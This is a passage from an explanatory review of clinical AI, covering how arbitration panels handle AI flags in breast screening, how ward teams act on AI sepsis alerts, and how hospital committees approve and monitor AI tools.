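Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms, so they already knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months and did not have to wait to find out. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. In the human arm, the researchers kept both original readers' decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's mammography system.

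The researchers then applied each centre's own rules to decide which images needed arbitration. There were 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human arm and 5,283 from the AI arm. Twenty-two experienced readers arbitrated every case in changing pairs. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn on the images.

The pairs removed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Warren and colleagues compare the 93 with all 8,732 arbitrations, but that total includes the human arm, where there was no AI to overrule. It is more useful to compare them with the 2,400 AI recalls that the pairs overruled, of which they make up 3.9%. The pairs therefore removed about 25 false recalls for every woman with cancer whose recall they overruled. ScreenTrustCAD still has no comparable figure.

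The effect on earlier detection was severe. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| When the cancer came to light | All cancers | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screening rounds | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round, about three years later | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
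| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm. After arbitration, the difference was 9, which could easily be due to chance. Replacing a reader with AI therefore did no measurable harm, but arbitration removed most of the early detection that might have made the replacement worthwhile.

Panels also missed cancers in the human arm, where no AI was involved. The original screening had found all 352 cancers in the first row, but when new pairs arbitrated the same women's images, they recalled only 326. They were working outside normal hours on decisions that no longer affected anyone's care, which may have made them less cautious.

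How many of the 93 overruled flags were really right? The count treats the AI as correct if it flagged a woman who had cancer, even if its box was on the wrong part of the breast. For nine women, nobody had recorded where the cancer was. The other 84 divide as follows:

| Where the AI's boxes were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer in at least one view, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
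| On one cancer but not on another in the same woman | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

The AI had pointed to a real cancer in 48 of the 84 women. In the other 36, the panel was right to see nothing suspicious inside the box, although recalling them might still have revealed their tumours. A system that flags enough people will flag some future cancers by chance. Google's system drew boxes for about 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, and choosing women at random at that rate would have picked out about 26 of the 371 whose cancers appeared later.

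The clearest failures are the cases of the 24 women whose only box was on the cancer. Even for them, recall might not have led to a diagnosis, since 80 of the 93 cancers were found only later and some may have been too small to confirm at the time.

### Other services' experience with AI-only flags

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used Mia, the AI system whose results had shifted with the X-ray equipment in earlier Scottish research. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran it as an additional reader for 10,889 women in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagreed, a third reader decided alone. The service released the AI's opinion only after the human readers had reached a decision. If Mia had flagged a woman whom they had not recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her images together,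 with instructions to recall women for subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

These groups carried out 1,345 extra reviews, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, which had ended without a recall, so an AI flag and a second look by a group corrected a human mistake in those cases.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the commercial system Transpara to the double reading of 15,356 women's mammograms in Germany. A consensus meeting of two readers and a programme director considered every flag. Including the AI's flags raised the number of images reviewed at these meetings from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers detected from 105 to 115. By subtraction, the meetings recalled 149 of the 861 women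 whom only the AI had flagged, and 10 of those 149 had cancer.

The results were very different at the Derby and Burton hospitals in England. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*, radiologists there ran a commercial AI in the background on 9,547 screening cases between December 2023 and March 2024. A group of readers reviewed the 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, whose further tests were normal.

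| Study | Who reviewed the AI-only flags | AI-only flags (share of all women) | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | 1,886 (3.4%) | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| GEMINI | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 (12.4%) | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two readers and a programme director | 861 (5.6%) | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |
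| Derby and Burton | A group of readers | 1,135 (11.9%) | 1 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 |

The German panel recalled women on AI-only flags at almost four times the Stockholm panel's rate, but it found only slightly more cancers per 1,000 flags. If the Stockholm panel had been dismissing many cancers that further tests would have confirmed, the German panel might be expected to find many more. This is only a hint that the Stockholm panel was not dismissing many such cancers, because the two programmes used different software on different women.

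At the rates seen in the other three services, Derby and Burton's 1,135 flags would have led to between 9 and 13 cancers being found. Finding none is unlikely to be bad luck. The AI may have worked badly on that unit's images, or the readers may have been much stricter about whom to recall. It is hard to tell which from the evaluation, because an extra cancer could count as the AI's only if the group agreed to recall the woman. The finding that the AI detected no additional cancers depends on the group having been right about the 1,134 women it sent home.

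The Derby and Burton radiologists had a second reason for calling the system unsafe, which doesn't depend on the group's judgement. The AI had missed eight of the 91 cancers the unit found, and both human readers had flagged seven of those eight.

The Hungarian study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), was the only one that didn't involve a group. It introduced an additional AI reader in three phases, from a pilot at one centre to a full live rollout. Lehnen and colleagues report that a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and that cancer detection rose by 7%. None of these studies gave the same flags to both one senior reader and a group, so they can't show which dismisses fewer cancers.

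### The work moves into arbitration

Replacing the second reader with AI removes one human reading for almost every woman but creates more disagreements to resolve. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulates this tradeoff using the past records of 115,973 women at five NHS services.

| | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI | Change |
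|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, in ordinary-read equivalents | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The totals match exactly if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. That looks like a rough assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. AI saves 115,973 reads and adds 4,668 arbitrations, so each arbitration would have to take as long as about 25 ordinary reads to cancel the saving. An earlier simulation by Sharma and Ng estimated that AI would reduce human workload by between 30.0% and 44.8%.

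Results at an individual service can differ considerably from the average. In Warren and colleagues' study, the number of arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. The estimated saving in reading time was still 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

These totals also don't show who does the work. Some NHS services let radiographers read screening mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, AI would reduce the radiographers' workload but send more cases to the senior readers who are hardest to replace. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports that the Derby and Burton team worries the extra arbitration could raise recall rates, particularly when less experienced readers lead it.

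Larger panels also increase the number of human reads. GEMINI's researchers simulated using Mia both to replace some second readings and to trigger extra reviews. Human reads fell by 31% when one person did each extra review, 25% when two did, and 19% when three did. A hospital that has three people judge every AI-only flag would therefore lose more than a third of the reduction it would get with one reviewer.

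A stricter AI threshold can save some of that time. With one, Mia would have sent 896 cases for extra review instead of 1,345, and the panel would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. Whether to do 449 more reviews to find one more cancer is a decision for tool review.

### Sound rejection or distrust?

GEMINI's panels gave reasons for their 1,290 dismissals. The most common, given in 53.6% of them, was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change. In another 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. In a few more, it had marked old surgical scars or areas that doctors had already investigated. Neither Mia nor Google's system takes earlier mammograms into account, so a panel that does has a good reason to overrule them.

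But earlier images can also reassure people wrongly. In Warren and colleagues' study, 75.3% of the 93 women with overruled cancers had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women in AI-arm arbitration. A slow-growing cancer may look much the same as it did three years before. Age may explain part of the gap, since older women are more likely both to have cancer and to have been screened before.

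False boxes probably contributed too, because a reader who sees one on obviously normal tissue may take the next one less seriously. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Google's system also gave no score or reason for its boxes, and Warren and colleagues suggest adding confidence values. But in Stockholm, the panel could see Lunit's scores and still dismissed 95% of AI-only flags.

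The Stockholm panel also knew that two colleagues had looked at each of those images and found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this "nudged" it towards dismissal. Giving weight to two experienced readers is sensible, but the panel seems to have given much less weight to the AI when it flagged nothing. It recalled 57% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and only 9 of those 360 women had cancer.

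Some of the cancers may just have been hard to see. AuntMinnie quotes the Stockholm researchers as cautioning that images flagged only by the AI may contain signs "less obvious for a radiologist". *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests the same, although it tested a single second reader rather than a panel. That reader rejected 13 cancers the AI flagged, and the missed cancers in the study were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries.

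Panels also have little chance to learn from their misses. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in the London study, 8,148 concerned women without cancer, so a pair that dismissed every case would have been right 93% of the time. In ordinary practice, missed cancers are found months or years later, when the readers have probably forgotten the image.

There is less evidence of a general distrust of machines. Only one of the 22 London readers had used AI before. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the tool and one did not trust it at all. Their complaints were specific. Twelve thought the tool flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it was unreliable for women with earlier images. These complaints are reasonable, since the tool ignores earlier images.

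In a rough comparison of the London study's two arms, among women whose cancers were found only later, the pairs recalled 21 of the 51 flagged in the human arm (41%) and 31 of the 124 flagged in the AI arm (25%). Distrust of the AI could explain this gap, but so could the AI's misplaced boxes.

A cleaner test would show panels the same image with the same marked area, but tell half of them that a radiologist made the mark and the other half that an AI did. Any difference in recall could then come only from the label. None of the panel studies described here did this, and in each the panel knew when a flag came from the AI.

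GEMINI may offer the next best evidence, because its panels recorded why they dismissed each flag. de Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers among the women they screened, and the three-year follow-up of the last women screened ends in October 2026. The panels dismissed some flags because nothing had changed since the woman's last mammogram. That reason is sound if these women rarely turn out to have cancer, but the panels have been relying on it too heavily if several of them do.

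## How do ward teams weigh AI alerts and predictions together?

A screening panel usually discusses an image after the woman has gone home, but an AI alert on a ward may concern a patient who could be in danger within hours. Suppose the 58-year-old woman has breast surgery, and two days later an AI system puts her at high risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A nurse sees the alert, goes to her bed and phones the doctor on call. The nurse says the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, which could account for her fast pulse, but her wound looks redder than it did in the morning. They agree on blood tests and antibiotics.

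The call is an informal two-minute discussion. The nurse supplies facts that the AI didn't have, and the doctor can question them straight away. But as on a ward round, the notes will probably record the plan without the reasoning, and if the doctor tells the nurse to stop worrying, the notes might not mention the alert at all.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

The best-known study of such calls, *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), followed the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke University's hospital system in North Carolina. Sepsis Watch is an AI system that estimates how likely a patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. According to Sendak, a doctor on the project, the health system's leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data specialists and clinicians in 2016. Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018.

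The system scored patients, and a dashboard displayed those at high risk. Nurses from the rapid response team, who normally go to patients who suddenly get worse, then phoned the doctors with the warnings. The doctors decided what to do, and the dashboard tracked whether patients received each part of the standard sepsis treatment.

Doctors sometimes met the nurses' calls with indifference and even suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article on the project. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner, said that when doctors asked why the AI had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

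The nurses found ways to make their calls to doctors more acceptable. They used what they knew about the doctors' schedules to call when a doctor was likely to listen, and they covered several patients in one call so that they wouldn't seem to be interrupting repeatedly. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the new system had disrupted the staff's habits and expectations, including who held power and how information travelled. According to PS News (2023), the work also included new communication protocols, training materials and workplace politics.

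HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that this work was emotionally difficult and affected the nurses' well-being. Saving up calls for a good moment makes the doctor more likely to act, but it could also delay a warning that is useful mainly because it comes early.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says that Duke has doubled its performance on a three-hour measure of sepsis care since the launch. The developer's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of experienced nurses phoning doctors about sepsis and checking that treatment followed. A hospital that bought the software without giving anyone the nurses' role might see a much smaller improvement.

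Neither Duke nor Elish and Watkins appear to have published an account of how the nurses' role has changed since 2020. The case is therefore good evidence of what happened when Sepsis Watch was new, but staff may handle its alerts differently now.

### A colleague's recommendation

Doctors and nurses at a community hospital in the northeastern United States were much less troubled by alerts they couldn't explain. They used another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them after TREWS had been in use for at least six months. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's old alert, which only checked a patient's measurements against fixed criteria. They also didn't think knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

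Clinicians' trust in TREWS came partly from watching it with their own patients and partly from other people. Many said they used it because a colleague or their department head had endorsed it, or because they had read about how researchers had tested it. They could also ask the development team questions and request changes.

The timing of the alerts may explain some of the difference from Duke. Clinicians at this hospital had asked for alerts they could verify, so TREWS sent one only after there was a sign that an organ was failing. A doctor who doubted the alert could check the patient at the bedside. Duke's Sepsis Watch estimated the risk of developing sepsis. When a doctor heard about that risk over the phone, the patient might still look well, and the doctor would naturally ask why the AI had rated the risk as high.

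A department head's endorsement is an informal review of a tool, and it spreads quickly because staff already trust the department head. But the endorsement is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Some clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients themselves and just follow the tool, and one had already seen this happen.

### What nurses check before they call

In many units, a nurse decides whether a warning reaches a doctor. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent three days in an intensive care unit for patients recovering from heart and chest surgery. Staff sorted bedside monitor alarms by colour. They spoke to or paged a doctor for a red alarm, chose between a call and a chat message for a yellow one depending on urgency, and often contacted nobody for a blue one.

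Nurses often checked the data before telling anyone else. A patient brushing their teeth can trigger an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm, and a ventilator alarm may only mean that a tube has come loose. One nurse estimated that 85% of the alarms were false. These were ordinary monitor alarms, but an AI system that uses the same data can make the same errors. It can also use outdated numbers, because nurses sometimes fall behind with their charting on a busy shift. A doctor who sees a risk score on a screen may not know about these problems, even though the bedside nurse does.

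An AI alert sent straight to a doctor's phone would skip the nurse's check, and one surgeon wanted no notification "until it is validated". But the check can also fail because of alarm fatigue, which all 14 people interviewed described. Staff hear so many alarms that they stop reacting to them, so a nurse may dismiss a correct warning along with the false ones, and the doctor would never know there was a warning to discuss.

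The unit already had an AI sepsis tool in its electronic records, but staff rarely used it because they thought it performed no better than their own judgement. Its developers had built it for inpatients generally, but many patients on this unit have cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood. This condition can look very like sepsis. One member of staff who had used sepsis alerts elsewhere said they could arrive four hours late, when the patient might already have recovered. The team seems to have shared the view that the tool was not worth their attention. They may well be right, but their view rests on impressions, as Barry and colleagues did not measure the tool's accuracy.

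### Ward rounds, and the preparation for them

More people can challenge a recommendation on a ward round than on a phone call. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. A team usually had four to ten members, including a senior physician, trainees, a pharmacist and the patient's nurse. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed what to do next. The group discussed the proposal, and the senior physician or an experienced non-physician clinician approved it. Teams typically saw five to ten patients in two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes each, which is far longer than many tumour boards have.

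Ward teams can also test an uncertain decision. When they weren't sure whether a patient with sepsis needed more fluid, they often gave a small amount and watched what happened. "Response to treatment is diagnostic information," one clinician said. A team that disagrees with an AI recommendation can sometimes settle the matter this way if the treatment is mild enough to try, though a tumour board deciding whether to operate can't.

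The researchers did not bring AI to these rounds. In a second study, they asked 25 physicians in specialist training to imagine preparing for a round. Each worked alone, reviewing the records of four real past patients and choosing a treatment for each to present to the team. A prototype AI system helped them with three of the patients.

For one patient, every version of the system mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these versions, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine decided to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered starting them. The groups are small, but the result suggests that doctors can consider a treatment just because it appears on the screen, regardless of the AI's advice about it.

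Some versions also displayed what doctors had done for the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. This could be persuasive, and in four cases physicians dropped a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it. But unlike a colleague who can give reasons, the database doesn't show why those doctors acted as they did, and a common treatment isn't always the best one.

No team then discussed these proposals, so the study can't show whether a round would have improved them. But it suggests that in real rounds, the senior physician may mistake an AI recommendation the trainee has adopted for the trainee's own idea. When the physician then agrees because the AI's output supports it, the team may count the AI's recommendation twice. The trainee can prevent this by saying what they thought before they looked at the AI's output and what changed their mind.

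### Who gets heard

A team can use what its members know about a patient only if they share it. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) studied how teams at three US hospitals decided which patients with failing hearts should receive an implanted pump. Each hospital held a formal weekly meeting, but senior physicians also made decisions in corridors and on ward rounds. The nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators, who spent more time with the patients, took no part in those decisions.

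Staff who attended the meetings didn't always have much say in them. At one hospital, physicians sat near the head of a 40-seat table, nurses in the middle and social workers at the far end, where the text on the screen was too small to read. Only people near the head joined the discussion. At another hospital, many more people spoke, and everyone present voted on the next step.

Yang and colleagues designed a slide for these meetings with a small AI survival prediction in the top corner. They hoped that when the prediction conflicted with the senior physician's view, a junior member could point to the chart instead of claiming to know better. The nurses and other non-physicians liked the idea. One wanted something visual that would make everyone "slow down a bit".

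The idea remains untested because the hospitals would not allow predictions for real patients. When the researchers showed slides about invented patients at two of the meetings, people were silent for a long time and then discussed whether the model was any good. They also read the same prediction in opposite ways. Some took a low chance of survival to mean that a pump would be futile, while others thought the patient needed one immediately.

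The senior physicians said their ideal AI tool would add context to the decision, as the nurses and coordinators did. They also admitted that they did not always take those colleagues' views into account. They could treat an AI prediction the same way, welcoming it in the meeting but seldom basing the decision on it.

One of the three hospitals had used real predictions before. For about a year, a nurse practitioner typed in each patient's data and showed the result at the meeting. The team stopped after two journal articles reported that the models were badly calibrated, meaning their predicted risks did not match what happened to patients. The team's own review of the tool depended on someone reading the right articles. Nobody described checking the predictions against the hospital's own results.

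*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes breast cancer meetings where nurses added details about the patient's life to what the doctors presented, and administrative staff pointed out errors in the record. The team also used a prognostic score, calculated from measurements such as the tumour's size and grade. Members could question the score because the people who had supplied the measurements were usually in the room.

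An AI recommendation without reasons would be harder to question in this way. Procter et al. argue that clinicians have to justify their decisions to colleagues and to the hospital, so someone at the meeting would have to supply the missing explanation. Sarro had to do this on the phone at Duke.

### What happens after the conversation

Ward staff, like screening panels, have little chance to learn whether they were right. If the doctor gives the woman antibiotics after the sepsis alert and she stays well, the treatment may have stopped an infection, or she may never have had one. If the doctor dismisses the alert and she becomes seriously ill that night, a different team may be on duty, and the nurse and doctor who discussed the alert may not hear about it. Clinicians who used TREWS said that seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert might persuade them to act earlier,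 but that can happen only if they find out what happened to those patients.

Without such feedback, people form their own impressions of a tool. Procter and colleagues describe radiologists who tried an early AI system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms but gave no reasons. One dismissed a mark because the computer often picked out flaws along the edge of the film. Knowing this would help other radiologists, but it came from memory, which tends to be partial, and they had no shared record to check it against. Procter and colleagues propose keeping a record of past AI outputs, staff decisions and what turned out to be true. A committee could also use this record instead of relying on anecdotes.

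But staff may not want a record of everything they say. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and Avnoon (2025) report from ongoing hospital fieldwork that teams readily used AI where they already had a fixed protocol, such as for detecting strokes on scans. But some avoided an AI tool's chat function for recording consultations between clinicians. The article is short and doesn't say how many teams did this. One plausible reason is that people speak more freely when nobody can read their doubts later. Recording every conversation might help a hospital learn more about its AI tools, but it might also make staff less candid about them.

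A brief entry about the outcome may be a reasonable compromise. Users of TREWS entered their assessment of the patient on the alert's page, and the hospital could count these entries without knowing what staff had said to each other. General chatbots are harder to track. If a doctor asks one about a patient on a personal phone and repeats its answer to a colleague, the hospital may have no record that AI was used. None of the studies described here examined such conversations.

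### Real tools and imagined ones

Several of these studies asked staff about AI they had never used, and others tested a prototype away from patient care.

| Study | Who took part | What AI they had |
|---|---|---|
| Elish and Watkins | Staff at Duke, over two years | Sepsis Watch, in real use |
| Henry and colleagues | 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital | TREWS, in real use |
| Raz and colleagues | Clinical teams in hospitals, fieldwork continuing | Tools in real use, including stroke detection |
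| Procter and colleagues, meetings | A breast cancer unit's team | A prognostic score, in real use |
| Procter and colleagues, mammograms | Breast screening radiologists | A prototype on trial |
| Barry and colleagues | 14 staff in one intensive care unit | A sepsis tool they rarely used, and an imagined one |
| Yang and colleagues | 17 heart-pump clinicians at three hospitals, and six other physicians | A mock-up with invented patients |
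| Sivaraman and colleagues, rounds | Six intensive care teams in four hospitals | None during the rounds, an imagined one in interviews |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, preparation | 25 physicians, each working alone | A working prototype with past patients |

People may treat a real tool differently from one they imagine. In Barry and colleagues' interviews, staff wanted a future system to alert them only when it was at least 75% confident, and one physician said they would ignore anything below 99.999999%. TREWS, which was in use at five hospitals, produced 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, even though only 38% of the evaluated alerts were for patients with confirmed sepsis, well below the 75% that the interviewed staff wanted.

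Staff can answer an alert without acting on it, and a general hospital differs from a heart surgery unit full of alarms. But the effort required to deal with a false alert probably matters too. The staff whom Barry and colleagues interviewed worried about another alarm interrupting their work. With TREWS, a false alert could take just a look at the patient and a short entry on a screen, and people may tolerate many more mistakes when each takes so little effort.

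## How do hospital AI committees approve and monitor tools?

In many hospitals, the AI governance committee decides whether to use a tool like the sepsis system that produced the alert about the 58-year-old woman.

Suppose the head nurse of the surgical wards asked for the system. Her request might go through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | What document results |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The head nurse, who applies and becomes the tool's owner | A request form |
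| Risk grading | The committee's chair or coordinator | A risk class, which sets how much review follows |
| Evidence review | Committee members, each for their own field | The vendor's answers and a written assessment |
| Local test | The committee sets the pass mark, and data staff run the test | A test report |
| Approval | The committee | A written decision with conditions |
| Go-live | The owner, with IT and training staff | A completed readiness checklist |
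| Monitoring | The owner reports, and the committee judges the report | Regular performance figures |
| Renewal or withdrawal | The committee | A renewed approval, or a date for switching the tool off |

In practice, hospitals merge or skip some of these steps. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, gives one of the fullest public accounts of a hospital's process, that of North Country Hospital in rural Vermont. The account is labeled "Sponsored by Symphonic". Batchelder founded Symphonic Healthcare Solutions, a consultancy that advises hospitals on governance, and Dale co-chairs North Country's AI committee, so both have an interest in presenting the process well. They don't report how many tools the committee has approved or how those tools have performed.

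### The request and the risk grade

North Country's committee grew out of a question about an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. In early 2025, doctors asked whether patients had to agree to its use, as they already did for a human scribe. The hospital's ethics committee recommended telling patients and asking for their consent. It also proposed a permanent group to deal with other AI tools.

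Anyone at North Country who wants an AI tool now fills in a form that covers what the tool does, which patient data it uses, its expected benefits and risks, its cost, and who will be responsible for it. Batchelder and Dale think the form "shifts the conversation from enthusiasm to evidence". The head nurse, for example, would have to say how often staff are late to notice sepsis in surgical patients. If nobody knows, the committee will struggle to tell later whether the tool helped.

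*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. Fourteen of them stress that a hospital should first identify the need or problem, but none provides a tool or guideline for doing so.

A request form also covers only the tools that somebody requests. Many arrive in upgrades to software the hospital already has. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their electronic records supplier. North Country plans to switch to Epic, the leading US records system, in spring 2027 and expects Epic to have added many more AI features by then. A committee therefore needs a list of the tools already in use as well as the request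 forms.

The committee then decides how much review a tool needs. North Country classifies tools as clinical, operational, administrative, embedded in a system it has already approved, or potentially eligible for a fast track. The fast track is only for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis, clinical decision support or other decisions about a patient's care. In 2022, researchers at Duke published a scheme with levels of review that, according to Alami and colleagues, range from "full committee evaluation" to "no further review".

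The sepsis system clearly needs a full review because a missed alert could delay treatment. Documentation tools are harder to grade. In the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*, the chief executive of Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, described an error in an AI summary. A nurse had noted that housekeeping staff had turned over a room, and the summary reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". This error seems harmless, but the same tool could garble a note about a drug, and the next doctor might act on it. A committee that grades tools by which department buys them could fast-track a summariser even though clinicians will rely on what it writes.

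### Evidence from the vendor and from the hospital's own patients

North Country sends AI vendors a questionnaire on validation, security, bias testing, how the product reaches its outputs, and how they maintain it. The questionnaire also covers how they prevent drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Committee members look for different problems in the answers. IT staff ask where the data goes, for instance, and an ethicist asks whether the tool could widen gaps in care between groups of patients. When the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences uses a company's language model, the company must guarantee in the contract that it won't retrain its general model on what the health system enters, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*.

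A vendor can give an honest figure that still misleads the committee. Suppose the vendor tested the sepsis system in emergency departments where 10% of patients had sepsis. It flagged 80% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On the surgical wards, only 2% of patients develop sepsis. Even if the system is exactly as good at telling the two groups apart, its alerts there will look very different:

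| Per 1,000 patients | Emergency department | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis (PPV) | 47% | 14% |

Staff would get about one false alert for each correct one in the emergency department, and about six for each correct one on the surgical wards. The surgical rate could be even higher in practice, because an operation can itself raise a patient's pulse and temperature, and the system may not have been trained to account for that.

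A silent test checks an AI system's alerts before anyone relies on them. The hospital runs the system on its current patients but hides the results from clinicians, and data staff later compare the alerts with what happened. Alami and colleagues found that three of the 19 frameworks recommend this method, including two from Duke. Because no nurse or doctor sees the alerts, a wrong one can't put a patient at risk, but the test also can't show whether clinicians would respond sensibly.

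Mass General Brigham in Boston evaluates models partly through a small pilot in which clinicians use the model and give feedback. They may find that an alert arrives during shift handover or takes too many clicks to dismiss. Their feedback is weaker evidence of accuracy, since health workers often accept wrong recommendations.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy precisely, and no form or committee can fix that. If a hospital tests the sepsis system on 1,000 surgical patients, about 20 will have sepsis. Suppose the system flags 16 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital can't tell a mediocre system from an excellent one. Staff would have only about ten men and ten women with sepsis to check whether the system works equally well for both. North Country is a critical access hospital, a US category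 for mostly remote hospitals with no more than about 25 beds, and could need years to collect even 20 cases.

### Approval with conditions

North Country's committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, and it writes a summary of its reasons. The listed options don't include outright refusal. A deferral lets the vendor return with better evidence, but it may also be a polite way to turn down a colleague's request.

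For the sepsis system, the committee might approve use on the surgical wards only, with alerts going to an experienced nurse instead of straight to doctors' phones. It might ask for results after six months and say in advance that it will reconsider the approval if fewer than 10% of flagged patients turn out to have sepsis. This limit is easier to agree on before the hospital has paid for the system and trained its staff, because after that, people who like the system can find reasons to give it a few more months.

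Every tool at North Country has a named "business owner", who remains responsible for reporting its results to the committee. Before a tool goes live, the hospital checks that staff have finished their training, the data is secure, and someone has defined how to measure performance.

A committee can also approve a tool in stages. WellSpan Health, a group of nine hospitals mainly serving rural and small communities, uses an AI assistant called ANNA to phone patients about overdue care and to monitor their safety. ANNA handles more than 140,000 calls a month. According to AHA, a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan lets ANNA act more independently. Reviewing so many calls is demanding, and it will work only if the reviewers stay attentive after thousands of uneventful ones.

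### Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal

North Country reviews each approved tool once a year and after any major upgrade. Staff can also report incidents between reviews, and the next section describes what happens to those reports.

Annual reviews are manageable for a hospital with a handful of AI tools but harder for one with dozens. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Reviewing each of the 70 once a year would take more than one review a week. If Inova keeps adding features at that rate, it will have over 210 in a year and need about four reviews a week, in addition to reviewing new requests.

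Inova used to track its AI tools in Word documents and spreadsheets. Vendors' performance reports each covered a single feature, so staff couldn't easily compare them. Inova is now developing a shared platform with a company called Signal 1, and the two have drawn up standard sets of measures for different kinds of AI. For example, a system that sorts patients into two groups needs a check on how well it separates them, while a text generator needs a check that its output is complete and matches the source. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says the standard sets provide about 95% of the measures a typical tool needs, and staff add the rest. He isn't a neutral judge of the platform, since Inova is helping to build it.

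Even with good measures, a committee can misread the figures because staff act on the alerts. Suppose the sepsis system flags 200 surgical patients in its first six months. If doctors ignored the alerts, 28 of these patients would develop sepsis, matching the 14% the committee expected from the silent test. But the alerts prompt doctors to give some of them early antibiotics, and ten recover before their organs are damaged. The records therefore count only 18 of the 200 as having sepsis, so successful treatment has lowered the system's PPV to 9%, below the committee's limit of 10%.

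To avoid withdrawing a useful tool for this reason, the committee could ask clinicians to read a sample of the flagged patients' notes and judge whether each had an infection when the alert appeared. It could also compare deaths and transfers to intensive care on similar wards with and without the system. Both take much more work than reading a dashboard. Most frameworks also leave some other effects out of monitoring. Alami and colleagues found only two that include fairness, cost and staff satisfaction.

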